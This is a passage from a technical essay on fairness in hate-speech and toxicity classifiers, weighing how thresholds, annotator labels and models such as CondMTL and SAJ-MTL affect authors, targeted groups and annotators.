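The low threshold is fairer to subjects and less fair to authors when fairness is measured by the gaps between groups' error rates, but not when it is measured by their ratios. The high threshold misses 60% of abuse about G and 40% of other abuse, and the low one misses 30% and 20%, so abuse about G is 1.5 times as likely to be missed at either threshold. G's authors are four times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged at the high threshold and three times as likely at the low one. Ratios alone would make the low threshold look at least as fair to both subjects and authors, although it triples the number of G's acceptable posts that the platform flags.

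The low threshold helps members of G by catching 45 more abusive posts about them, but it also wrongly flags 76 more of the posts they write. Across the whole collection, it catches 105 more abusive posts and wrongly flags 334 more acceptable ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss an abusive post than to flag an acceptable one.

If the platform used the low threshold only for posts about G, it would catch 70% of abuse about G and 60% of other abuse, but most of the extra false alarms would fall on G's own authors. People often write about their own group, so suppose that 500 of the 950 acceptable posts by G's members are about G, but only 200 of the 8,600 by others. If the false-alarm rates for each group of authors stay as in the table, false alarms rise from 38 to 78 for G's authors and from 86 to 92 for everybody else. G's authors get 40 of the 46 extra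 false alarms, and the gap between the two groups' false-alarm rates is 7.1 points, nearly as wide as if the platform had lowered the threshold for every post.

At the same setting, commercial moderation services make different errors on different kinds of text. When Hartmann and colleagues ran five of them on HateXplain's short, explicit posts, every service wrongly flagged more than 40% of the acceptable posts and missed at most 21% of the hateful ones. On ToxiGen, where the hate is veiled, misses were the main problem, and Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perspective wrongly flagged no more than 17% of the harmless sentences. A forum that lowered its threshold to catch more veiled hate would presumably remove even more blunt but harmless posts.

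### The same decisions with different labels

Now suppose the threshold stays low and only the labels change. G's own annotators judged 950 posts by G's members acceptable. A majority vote of mostly outside annotators might call 60 of these abusive, perhaps because they contain reclaimed slurs. If the classifier had flagged 50 of the 60, those 50 would no longer count as false alarms. G's authors would then have 114 − 50 = 64 false alarms on 950 − 60 = 890 acceptable posts, a rate of 7.2%. The gap with other authors would fall from 8 points to 3.2, though the classifier's decisions had not changed.

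The figures for subjects change too. If the 60 posts are about G, the classifier now appears to catch 155 of 210 abusive posts about G, or 74%, and the recall gap falls from 10 points to about 6.

A vote can also hide misses. Suppose it leaves those 60 posts alone but labels 30 of the 45 missed posts about G acceptable, as the mainlanders did with the veiled remarks that Mara and Teo objected to. Recall for abuse about G rises to 105 of 120, or 87.5%, and the auditor concludes that the platform protects G better than it protects anyone else.

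Both kinds of distortion are plausible, since Suvarna and colleagues found that outsiders judged posts about Black people more harshly than insiders did, and posts about Asian people more leniently. A platform therefore cannot settle fairness to authors and subjects before it considers fairness to annotators.

Giving some annotators more influence can also leave other groups less protected. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used judgements by 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each person had rated how toxic some of the comments were and said whether they should be removed. Chen and Lee simulated teams of 20 moderators with chosen demographic mixes. For each comment, one team member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. Chen and Lee then measured how much of the toxicity each group perceived had been removed.

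As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Teams that matched the US population also treated groups unequally. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5% across four realistic teams. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users did as well as others only when about 40% of the team was lesbian, gay or bisexual, or about 70% when a majority of five moderators decided each comment. A small group with its own view of what is toxic can therefore be represented in proportion to its size and still lose most of the decisions.

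This is evidence about readers more than subjects, because Chen and Lee grouped people by who saw the toxicity, not by whom the comments were about. Their measure also leaves out authors. Deleting every comment would achieve a 100% reduction for everyone, so some of the "protection" in the simulation may come from removing comments that most people would have left up.

### Accuracy parity and equalized odds

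Gupta and colleagues argue that a platform usually cannot meet all the fairness conditions at once. Under their theorem, a classifier can satisfy both accuracy parity and equalized odds only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts at random. The two conditions treat authors and subjects differently. Accuracy parity adds misses and false alarms together, so extra misses for one group can offset extra false alarms for another, whereas equalized odds compares each kind of error separately.

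The relationship between them takes only a few lines to derive. Let p be a group's base rate, R the recall and S the true negative rate, which is the share of acceptable posts that the classifier leaves alone (100% minus the false-alarm rate). Correct decisions are the abusive posts that it flags and the acceptable ones that it does not, so

accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × S

Under equalized odds, R and S are the same for both groups, and only the base rates, p₁ and p₂, differ. Subtracting one group's accuracy from the other's gives

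accuracy gap = (p₁ − p₂) × R − (p₁ − p₂) × S = (p₁ − p₂) × (R − S)

Gupta and colleagues illustrate their theorem with two groups whose base rates are 50% and 10%. Both groups have a recall of 80% and a true negative rate of 70%. The formula gives an accuracy gap of 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 points, which matches the accuracies they report, 75% and 71%.

The accuracy gap between groups is zero if the base rates are equal, as in the theorem, but also if recall equals the true negative rate. For example, a non-random classifier that flags 90% of abusive posts and leaves 90% of acceptable ones alone is 90% accurate for every group, whatever the base rates.

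Gupta and colleagues do find this exception in their appendix proof, where they write it as "recall plus false-alarm rate equals one", which is the same condition. They then wrongly describe such a classifier as guessing. A classifier that guesses flags abusive and acceptable posts at the same rate, so its recall equals its false-alarm rate. Flagging 30% of posts at random would satisfy equalized odds, but with base rates of 50% and 10% the accuracies would be 50% and 66%, so guessing does not generally produce accuracy parity. A guessing classifier meets the condition only if it flags exactly half the posts.

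The paper's own example is nearly a counterexample. To illustrate accuracy parity, Gupta and colleagues give a second classifier that is 77% accurate for both groups. Its false-alarm rate is 23% for both, and its recall is 77% for one and 75% for the other. Recall differs only because the smaller group has 20 positive posts, and 77% of 20 is not a whole number. With more posts, the classifier would meet both conditions exactly at 77% accuracy.

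They also state a second theorem, that the false positive and false negative equality differences that Dixon's team introduced can be zero alongside accuracy parity only when base rates are equal. But these differences are zero exactly when equalized odds holds, so the same exception applies. The proof ends with an equation that is true for any base rates.

The correct result was already in a paper that Gupta and colleagues cite as their source for accuracy parity. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) derived the same formula, written as the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the false-alarm and miss rates, and concluded that a classifier can satisfy both conditions. They also trained a classifier that came close to doing so, using census data in which 31% of men and 11% of women earned more than 50,000 dollars. Their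 method reduced the gap in error rates almost to zero and kept the equalized odds gap small, but it made more errors overall. The other methods left an error gap of about 12 points.

Relying on the exception in moderation produces many false alarms because abuse is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts are abusive, and the platform sets its threshold so that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both 15%. It catches 170 abusive posts and wrongly flags 1,470 acceptable ones, so about nine in ten flags are mistakes. Most platforms would choose a higher threshold, accept more misses and give up exact accuracy parity. Gupta and colleagues are therefore right that the two conditions conflict in practice.

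How much this matters depends on the base rates. In the earlier audit, 15% of posts about islanders and 5% of posts about mainlanders were abusive. With a recall of 80% and a true negative rate of 90% for both groups, the accuracies would be 88.5% and 89.5%, a difference few people would care about. The difference is larger in Gupta and colleagues' task, detecting whom a post is about. About half of the posts they used from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus concern Black people, and fewer than one in twenty concern Native Americans. A detector with 70% recall and a 95% true negative rate for both groups would therefore have an accuracy gap of about 11 points.

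Even there, the theorem does not bear on their experiments, which report balanced accuracy, an average of recall and the true negative rate that does not depend on the base rate. Any classifier that meets equalized odds has equal balanced accuracy for all groups, but the reverse is not true. A recall of 60% with a true negative rate of 80% gives the same balanced accuracy as a recall of 80% with a true negative rate of 60%, though the first classifier is worse for subjects and the second for authors.

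### How much of the conflict comes from weak models

A perfect classifier would satisfy equal opportunity, equalized odds and accuracy parity together, whatever the base rates. A good one would come close, because the gap between two groups' error rates can't exceed the larger of the two rates. If a model misses no more than 5% of abuse about any group, the recall gap is at most 5 percentage points.

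A better model also reduces the harm to authors when a platform lowers its threshold to catch more abuse. At an AUC of 50%, abusive and harmless posts have the same spread of scores, so lowering the threshold enough to raise recall by ten points also raises the false-alarm rate by ten points. As AUC approaches 100%, the platform can catch more abuse with almost no increase in false alarms.

Sabadin and colleagues measured how far existing systems are from that. They tested the three guard models, a keyword list and a toxicity classifier on sentences from HateCheck and its counterparts in ten other languages. The test checked whether a system gave higher scores to veiled hate, which contains no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, than to harmless sentences that look like hate, such as replies that quote it. They compared each system's AUC with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers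 who had labelled the same sentences. The two measures are equal for a judge who answers only yes or no. The table gives the results for four of the languages.

| | English | French | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 43% | 53% | 48% | 50% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 53% | 56% | 64% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 73% | 68% | 55% | 54% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 84% | 80% | 59% | 54% |
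| PolyGuard | 87% | 79% | 59% | 54% |
| Native-speaking annotators | 99% | 70% | 86% | 92% |

In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system scored reliably lower than the annotators, by 6 to 55 points. AUC covers every threshold, so choosing a better one would not have closed these gaps.

Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the human standard was low. French annotators had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful, so those sentences are probably contested. The fourth exception was PolyGuard in Dutch.

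Two of the three researchers work at Tuteliq, and the third advises it. The company develops the approach they recommend, in which a system judges what a message does instead of how it is worded. They found that five other systems do poorly, but this is not evidence that Tuteliq's approach would do better. They also used only about 20 sentence patterns for veiled hate in each language.

The keyword list flagged 53% of harmless sentences in English and 4% in Arabic, where it missed all of the veiled hate. In languages where it flagged more harmless sentences, it tended to miss less hate (a correlation of −0.91 across the eleven languages). This is the familiar trade-off between authors and subjects, and the number of words on the list determined which group the errors harmed more.

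PolyGuard did not follow that pattern. It raised the most false alarms in Arabic, and it also missed 16% of veiled hate there, against at most 6% in any other language except Hindi. Arabic speakers were therefore worse off both as authors and as people needing protection. A model that understood Arabic better could help them in both roles, so the apparent conflict here is mostly due to the model's poor understanding of Arabic.

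The more capable models did not improve results for every language, though. The larger Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard both averaged an AUC of 81% across nine of the languages, up from 65% for the small model, but Arabic improved by only four points and romanised Hindi not at all. The gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew from 20 points for the small model to 29 for the larger one and 33 for PolyGuard. More data would presumably help, since Suvarna and colleagues found that their model's accuracy rose each time they trained it on more of their English collection.

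General language models do much better on English test sentences, where Wang and Song reported balanced accuracies above 95%, but some errors remain. Of their four models, MiniMax treated subjects most evenly. Changing only the name of the group changed its verdict on 0.9% of the hateful templates, against 10.5% for Hy4. Yet MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences (16%) that quote hate in order to oppose it, though it often noted in its explanation that the sentence was quoting hate. These errors harm authors who are defending the same groups that the model protects evenly.

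Having a person review the posts that the model classifies with low confidence would avoid some of these mistakes, but only if the model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. MiniMax reported at least 90% confidence on 84% of its errors.

All four models failed on the same 26 cases. Wang and Song would have expected about three shared failures if the errors were independent. In 24 of the 26, the sentence abused an individual or a group without protected status, such as "You are human garbage." The models labelled these sentences as hate speech, but HateCheck does not. A stronger model would not remove this kind of error. The platform has to decide whether its rule covers personal abuse, and that decision determines whether the flag wronged the author or protected the subject.

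Some conflicts would persist even with a clear rule, because the text alone does not show whether the rule was broken. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which a 13-year-old might receive from an unknown adult or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. Reclaimed slurs have the same problem. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of attitudes to reclaimed language, treats it as essential to know whether the user identifies with the community that reclaimed the word.

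Suppose 100 people post the same sentence containing a slur, 70 as a joke among friends and 30 as an insult. A classifier that uses only the sentence has to flag all 100 posts or none, so it either treats 70 authors unfairly or leaves 30 insults up, however well it interprets the language. Information about the author or the conversation could separate the two cases, but using it would reduce privacy somewhat.

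People who understand a post in the same way may still disagree about whether a platform should act on it. In Chen and Lee's data, women were more likely than men to want a comment removed (33% against 30%), although they did not rate the comments as more toxic. *IYKYK* asked annotators from the communities concerned how a slur was being used, and asked separately whether a moderation model should report the post, because people who agree on the intent can have different thresholds for flagging it. Even if a model always identified the intent correctly, the platform would still have to decide which of those annotators to follow.

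## Modelling authors, subjects and annotators together

To follow particular annotators, a platform needs a classifier that can distinguish annotators' views and recognise which group a post is about. An ordinary classifier does neither, because it learns to predict a single score for each post from a single label. Researchers have added authors, subjects and annotators to their models one at a time, beginning with subjects.

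### A branch for each group of subjects

Some insults, such as "scum", are used against anyone, while others, such as the line about lateness aimed at islanders, target a particular group. A single classifier for all posts mainly learns the most common abuse in its data. A separate classifier for each group has fewer examples and cannot learn shared kinds of abuse from other groups' data. Multi-task learning is a compromise that uses one network with early layers shared by all groups and later branches for particular groups.

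CondMTL (conditional multi-task learning), a 2023 model by Gupta and colleagues, passes a comment through DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that stays fixed during training, and then through a shared layer. Three branches then estimate whether the comment is toxic at all, whether it is toxic towards men, and whether it is toxic towards women.

Ordinary multi-task training needs a label for every branch, so earlier work labelled the comment "I hate men" as "non-toxic" for the women's branch. That branch then learned that a hateful sentence was harmless, a problem Gupta and colleagues call label contamination. CondMTL leaves the label blank instead.

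| Comment | Ordinary training, men's branch | Ordinary training, women's branch | CondMTL, men's branch | CondMTL, women's branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate everybody" | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| "I hate men" | Toxic | Non-toxic | Toxic | No label |
| "I love women" | Non-toxic | Non-toxic | No label | Non-toxic |

Of the 7,099 toxic comments in the training data, 4,560 were about women and the other 2,539 were only about men. Ordinary training would label those 2,539 as harmless for the women's branch, so more than a third of the toxic comments it trained on would be mislabelled.

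CondMTL applies its rule through the loss. For the branch of group k,

loss = average, over comments about k, of w × (−log p)

where p is the probability that the branch gave to the correct label and w is a weight that is larger for the rarer label. About 15% of the comments were toxic, which makes w about 3.3 for toxic comments and 0.6 for the rest. A comment about men alone therefore trains the shared layer, the general branch and the men's branch, and has no direct effect on the women's branch.

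| Model | Recall, comments about men | Recall, comments about women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 23.8% | 23.6% | 0.2 points |
| Ordinary multi-task training | 4.2% | 2.8% | 1.4 points |
| CondMTL | 28.7% | 31.2% | 2.5 points |

CondMTL caught the most abuse against both women and men, but it also had the widest gap in recall between them, because recall rose more for women. An auditor who looked only at the gap would choose separate classifiers, which would leave both groups less protected.

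Judging by the precision figures (precision is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic), CondMTL caught about 157 more toxic comments about women in the test data than the separate classifiers did, but it also wrongly flagged about 180 more harmless ones, which is worse for their authors. The paper gives no AUC, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from ranking comments better and how much from flagging more of them. The separate classifiers might have matched CondMTL's recall at a lower threshold. CondMTL also has to know whom a comment is about. Human labels supplied this information in the test, but a subject detector would have to supply it in use.

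### Describing the annotator to the model

CondMTL learns from one label per comment. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) kept every annotator's rating and gave the model a description of each annotator. The input might first describe the annotator as a white woman aged 55 to 64 with a bachelor's degree, who often sees toxic posts and considers them a problem. The comment follows, and the model predicts that annotator's rating from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). They wrote the descriptions in ordinary sentences so that the model could draw on what it had already learned about such people.

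A second model lists the groups that a comment targets. The program then finds annotators who belong to those groups and predicts their ratings. A platform could send a comment for human review whenever the targeted groups' predicted ratings differ from the majority's.

Adding either demographics or survey answers to the text reduced the average error in predicting one person's rating from 0.88 to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. The error in predicting the average rating among members of the targeted group fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The system was weakest at identifying the targeted groups. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, the second model named exactly the right groups in 58% and at least some of them in 81%.

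The model may have recognised individual people more than groups. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one annotator, and because the researchers divided the data by comment, most annotators in the test set had probably appeared in training too. Orlikowski and colleagues faced the same ambiguity. However, adding an identifying number for each annotator made the predictions slightly worse, although Fleisig and colleagues suspect that a language model makes poor use of such numbers.

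Detailed descriptions also intrude on annotators' privacy. Most single traits made predictions worse than using no information about the annotator, and with gender alone the error was 1.0. But three answers together (race, whether the person thinks toxic posts are a problem, and which social media they use) worked as well as the full demographic description. A follow-up, *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024), reached an error of 0.69 with a general language model and reported that annotators' true demographics helped only somewhat.

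### Adding annotators and subjects

SAJ-MTL (Stakeholder-Aware Joint Multi-Task Learning), which Gupta and colleagues published in November 2026, requires only each annotator's group membership. The obvious way to extend CondMTL would be to add a branch for every pairing of annotator group and subject group, such as Asian annotators judging posts about Black people. That would take 16 branches with four groups on each side and 400 with 20, and many pairings have only about 1% of the labels.

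SAJ-MTL instead has one module for each annotator group and one for each subject group, 40 modules in place of 400, and adds the relevant two together:

z = h(x) + W_a e_a + W_t e_t

score = g_a(z) + g_t(z)

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that represents post x. The model learns a short list, e_a, for each annotator group and another, e_t, for each subject group. The matrices W_a and W_t convert these lists to the same length as h(x). Each group also has a head, g_a or g_t, which turns z into scores for "toxic" and "non-toxic". A standard function converts the summed scores into probabilities.

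During training, each label changes only the parts of the model it concerns. When Mara, an islander, marks a remark about islanders as abusive, training adjusts the shared layers, the module for islander annotators and the module for islanders as subjects. Paul is a mainlander, so his label on the same remark adjusts the module for mainlander annotators instead of the one for islander annotators. For a rare pairing, such as islanders judging posts about mainlanders, the model can then use two modules that each learned from many other labels.

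Gupta and colleagues compared two ways of preparing the labels. Suppose three islanders label Ines's joke and two of them call it abusive. The "across groups" protocol (AG) gives islanders a single label, abusive. The "across and within groups" protocol (AWG) trains on all three labels. Since the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of "abusive" labels, AG pushes the islanders' probability for the joke towards 1 and AWG pushes it towards two thirds. The difference matters when a platform averages those probabilities.

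### Working out a decision from π(a,t)

After training, the model can estimate for any post how likely each annotator group is to call it toxic. The platform then combines these estimates using the prioritisation weights:

P(toxic) = sum over annotator groups a of π(a,t) × P(toxic according to a)

The weights for each subject group t add up to 1, and the model calls the post toxic if the result is above 0.5. Suppose that, for a post about islanders, it estimates a probability of 0.7 for islanders and 0.4 for mainlanders.

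| Weight on islanders | Weight on mainlanders | Combined probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | Flag |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 | Flag |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.07 + 0.36 = 0.43 | Leave up |

If w is the islanders' weight, the combined probability is 0.4 + 0.3w, which reaches 0.5 at w = 1/3. If one person in ten is an islander and the platform weights annotators by population share, it leaves the post up. With any islander weight above 1/3, it takes the post down. The weights don't affect the decision when both groups' probabilities are on the same side of the threshold. At 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the platform flags the post whatever the weights.

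The weights are applied after training, so a platform can change them without building a new model, and an auditor can rerun old posts under other weights to see which decisions depend on them. Jury learning offers similar control, but it predicts the verdicts of named individuals, whereas SAJ-MTL predicts a group's verdict. Gupta and colleagues list several grounds for choosing weights, including a targeted group's stake in the result, equal voice and platform policy. They also warn that somebody could set π to favour an already privileged group, so they want platforms to disclose it.

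The formula handles one subject group at a time. For a post about both islanders and fishermen, the platform would need another rule, such as flagging the post if the formula would flag it for either group.

### Results with known and detected subjects

Gupta and colleagues tested SAJ-MTL on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, using four racial groups as both subjects and annotators. They compared it with CondMTL and with TextAug, a version of Fleisig and colleagues' approach that describes only the annotator's group. F1 combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1, and macro F1 averages it over the groups, giving each equal weight. The SAJ-MTL column is for AWG.

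| Measure | SAJ-MTL | TextAug | CondMTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, people labelled the subjects | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Recall, posts about Asian people | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Recall, posts about Black people | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Recall, posts about Latinx people | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Recall, posts about white people | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Recall gap | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Macro F1, a program detected the subjects | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
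| Recall gap, a program detected the subjects | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The gap narrowed because recall rose for every group, and rose most for the groups where it had been lower. This is better than narrowing it by lowering recall on posts about Black people. SAJ-MTL still missed 47% of the posts about Asian people that counted as toxic.

The choice of protocol made little difference. AG reached a macro F1 of 0.64. Its recall matched AWG's for Asian, Black and Latinx subjects and was lower only for white subjects, at 0.54 against 0.57. Gupta and colleagues attribute AWG's advantage to groups with more internal disagreement, "especially" white annotators. A simpler explanation is that comments in this corpus have under three labels on average and three quarters of the labels come from white annotators. Two Asian annotators, for example, seldom rated the same comment, so AWG had little within-group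 disagreement to keep.

Automatic subject detection lowered every model's macro F1. The detector labelled 1,147 of 7,394 posts about Asian people as being about white people. With all the weight on the in-group, each of those posts would be scored using the predicted view of white annotators, and the view of Asian annotators would have no influence. Spreading the weight over several groups would limit the harm.

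The tests also covered a second dataset, published by Deepak Kumar and colleagues in 2021, of toxicity ratings on comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. On this dataset, AG reached a macro F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for TextAug and 0.56 for CondMTL, and AWG did better still. The dataset has no subject labels, and the paper does not report the detector's accuracy on it.

### How much of the improvement to believe

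Every published result gives in-group annotators all the weight. The labels that count as correct are therefore in-group labels, such as Black annotators' labels on posts about Black people. This puts CondMTL at a disadvantage. It gets no information about who gave each label, and three quarters of its training labels came from white annotators, so it estimates something like the average annotator's view and its score drops wherever the in-group differs. TextAug is a better comparison, though it may have been at a disadvantage too. Its language model was the only one updated during training, and the paper's appendix gives a single learning rate of 0.001 for every model. Engineers usually fine-tune such models with learning rates at least 20 times smaller, because large ones can erase what the model has already learned.

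In-group labels are also an unreliable ground truth. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* asked community members whether a moderation model should report posts containing slurs, once assuming the author belonged to the community and once assuming the author was an outsider. Their agreement ranged from −0.06 to 0.25, where 0 is chance. The study had only 21 annotators, recruited through AI research networks, and slurs are especially contested. Still, if 70% of a group would call a post toxic, even a model that correctly predicts the majority label will disagree with 30% of the group's labels. Some of the gap between a macro F1 of 0.65 and a perfect score may therefore be unavoidable.

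The figures for the smaller groups come from very little data. White annotators' judgements of posts about white people make up 68% of all the in-group labels, while Asian annotators gave only 621 labels on posts about Asian people in the corpus. A fifth of the posts went into the test set, so it has roughly 124 of those 621 labels. If half of them were "toxic", the recall of 0.53 has a standard error of about six points. The ±0.01 in the paper reflects only the variation between training runs.

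The paper gives no results for equal or proportional weights, so the claim that a platform can adjust π freely is untested. It also cannot give false-alarm rates by author group, because the corpus does not record who wrote the posts.

*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) found much smaller benefits on the same corpus. Adding annotators' demographics to several kinds of trained model changed AUC by between −0.11 and +0.60 points, from about 87% with the text alone. The studies are not strictly comparable, because Cai and Zafarani dropped comments labelled "unclear", tested on annotators who were not in the training data and scored the models on everybody's labels. Only 23% of the labels in SAJ-MTL's data are in-group, so a real gain on them could nearly disappear in an overall average. Still, the result suggests that much of SAJ-MTL's lead comes from the labels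 it is scored on and the models it is compared with.

Cai and Zafarani also ran a control that would strengthen the SAJ-MTL paper. They shuffled the demographics among the annotators, which keeps the extra inputs but breaks their link to the people they describe. In their most favourable setting, real demographics raised AUC by 1.3 points and shuffled ones lowered it slightly.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached a more optimistic conclusion on both collections used for SAJ-MTL. A model given each annotator's full set of traits predicted individual labels with an F1 of 0.73 for hate speech and 0.65 for toxicity, compared with 0.61 and 0.54 for a model without traits that had a separate output for each annotator. But they did not test a model trained on individual labels with only the text as input. The same annotators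 also appeared in training and test, so the model could have used a full set of traits to identify individual annotators. Neither problem affects Cai and Zafarani's results on the hate speech corpus.

Cai and Zafarani suggest using demographics only where the text leaves room for doubt:

final score = text score + α × demographic correction

The gate α is near 0 when the text-only model is confident and near 1 when it is unsure. This raised AUC by 0.2 to 0.3 points on the hate speech corpus and by 2.3 to 4.2 points on POPQUORN, a smaller set of comments chosen to provoke disagreement, where the same annotators did appear in training and test. The gains came mostly from contested comments, and the correction sometimes made predictions worse where everyone agreed. The gate would do little for Mara and Teo, however. If nine in ten annotators find a veiled remark harmless, the text-only model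 will be fairly confident that it is harmless, and the gate will stay mostly closed on the posts where islanders see something others miss.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how similarly they label, rather than by demographics, and trains one model component per cluster. This did better than both majority voting and modelling each annotator separately. Mara and Teo might end up in a cluster with like-minded mainlanders. That probably helps prediction, but a platform could no longer choose how much weight to give islanders.

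### What adding the parts can express

SAJ-MTL's modules are added together, which limits the disagreements it can represent. How tight the limit is depends on the heads. The paper's appendix says that W_a and W_t are linear, but does not specify the layers inside the heads. If each head is linear too, the score for "toxic" simplifies to

score = (u_a + v_t) · h(x) + c(a,t)

where u_a and v_t are the heads' weights and c(a,t) is a constant for the pairing that does not depend on the post. Subtracting the mainlanders' score from the islanders' gives

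difference = (u_islander − u_mainlander) · h(x) + c(islander,t) − c(mainlander,t)

This form can represent islanders being more sensitive than mainlanders to jokes about lateness, whoever the joke is about, and being stricter about every post concerning islanders. It has no separate term for the case that matters most in Ines's example, where a remark about lateness offends islanders in particular because it is about them.

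The limit is less strict than it seems, because h(x) represents the whole post, including the word "islanders". The shared layers could learn a feature for islanders and lateness appearing together, and the islanders' head could give that feature extra weight. Heads with hidden layers, like the branches of CondMTL, would remove the limit. A shared layer the size of CondMTL's plus eight linear heads would have about 400,000 trainable parameters. SAJ-MTL has 626,133, so it contains further layers, though these could be outside the heads.

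Gupta and colleagues say that SAJ-MTL has 18% fewer trainable parameters than a model with a branch for each pairing. But that model had four branches, and four groups on each side make 16 pairings, so it presumably covered only the in-group ones. With 16 branches of the same size, it would have about 1.58 million parameters, and SAJ-MTL would have 60% fewer. Gupta and colleagues also describe the results of SAJ-MTL and the four-branch model as comparable. If the four-branch model did learn only from in-group labels, a platform that intends to follow the in-group alone may not need SAJ-MTL. The additive design is useful to a platform that wants to mix several groups' views, but Gupta and colleagues did not test that case.

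### Whether to judge words by who wrote them

Gupta and colleagues propose including the author's group in the same additive way, as a third set of modules, but have not tried it. No published model appears to cover all three parties, though earlier work has included the author alone or with one other party. *D3CODE* (2024) describes a 2015 study in which giving text classifiers the author's age or gender consistently improved them, and a 2021 study that predicted annotators' labels partly from their feelings about the author.

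There is a good argument for including the author when a post contains a slur. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) inserted eight LGBTQ slurs into 109 sentence patterns from non-binary people's tweets and asked six transgender and non-binary annotators to judge each result twice. The annotators called 15.5% harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur names and 82.4% if the author did not. Part of this difference came from the instructions, in which most of the criteria for harm, including using a slur pejoratively, applied only to outsiders. In *IYKYK*, the supposed author made less difference once annotators considered a use derogatory.

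The benefit depends on knowing the author's group. Suppose a platform receives 100 posts by members and 100 by outsiders, harmful at the rates that Dorn and colleagues found, and flags only the outsiders' posts. If it always knows the author's group, it makes 33 mistakes, counting both misses and false alarms. If it guesses the group correctly 80% of the time, it makes about 60. If it flags every post, it needs no information about authors but makes 102 mistakes. Even a rough guess would therefore help with slurs, though a fifth of the members would still be treated as outsiders.

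A model that is told the author's group may still use that information poorly. When Dorn and colleagues assumed in-group authors, only 18% of the posts that GPT-3.5 flagged were harmful, barely above the 15.5% that flagging every post would have given. Telling it the author's group and showing it worked examples raised this to 31%, and the best model, Llama 2, reached 40%. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

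For posts in general, the author's group is a poor input. If annotators marked most of the island-dialect posts in the training data as abusive, a model with an islander-author module can learn to give islanders' posts higher abuse scores, including a complaint about a late bus, which builds unfairness to authors into the classifier. With linear heads, the additive form has a similar weakness on slurs, because it would learn to lower the score by a fixed amount whenever an islander writes about islanders. It would also lower the score when an islander uses a slur to hurt another islander, and Dorn and colleagues found that most harmful in-group uses labelled somebody else.

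It is better to use the author's group to measure and limit false alarms during training, and then leave it out of the decision. The classifier scores Ines's joke without any information about who she is, but training penalises it for flagging islanders' acceptable posts more often than mainlanders'. When a slur's meaning depends on the speaker, the conversation is still a better guide than a guess about the speaker's identity.

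### Which data cover which parties

Training with such a penalty requires posts labelled with the groups of the author, subject and annotators. In 2023, Fleisig and colleagues knew of no dataset that combined individual ratings with sufficiently detailed annotator demographics and subject labels, so they trained their two models on different datasets. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus now supplies all three, but not the author's group.

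| Collection | Author's group | Subject's group | Annotators' groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | No | Yes, for part of it | No |
| Measuring Hate Speech | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kumar's toxicity ratings | No | No | Yes |
| POPQUORN | No | No | Yes |
| ModelCitizens | No, a machine wrote the statements | Yes | Yes |
| Dorn's slur sentences | Supposed, not real | Yes | Yes, all in-group |
| Blodgett's tweets | Guessed from dialect | No | No abuse labels |

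Dorn's sentences come closest to covering authors, subjects and annotators, but with six annotators and one family of slurs, they are better suited to testing a classifier than to training one. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, contains only harmless examples, so it can be used to measure false positives but not false negatives.

Dividing the data three ways also leaves few labels in each cell. With four groups for each party, there are 64 combinations of author, subject and annotator. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Latinx annotators gave 551 labels on posts about Asian people. If a tenth of those posts had Black authors, that combination would have about 55 labels.

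### A possible joint objective

The pieces above can be combined into one training objective. The version below is a synthesis, which nobody has tested. It minimises

J = L + λ_S × Σ (R_t − R_u)² + λ_A × Σ (F_r − F_s)²

The first sum runs over pairs of subject groups t and u, and the second over pairs of author groups r and s.

- L is the label loss under π. For each post, take the share of each annotator group that called it abusive and average these shares using the weights π(a,t). The result, q, is the post's label. If p is the classifier's score, the post's loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and L is the average over all posts.
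- R_t stands in for recall on posts about group t. It is the average score of those posts, with each post counting in proportion to q.
- F_s stands in for the false-alarm rate of authors in group s. It is the average score of their posts, with each post counting in proportion to 1 − q.
- λ_S and λ_A set how heavily the two kinds of gap count.

R and F use average scores because training adjusts a model in small steps, and a tiny change in a score does not change the count of flags. Gupta and colleagues made the same point in 2023, when they left a fairness measure out of CondMTL's loss. They noted that a team mainly concerned with the gap between groups would need a version of the measure that training can optimise, and cited methods that do this for equal opportunity or equalized odds.

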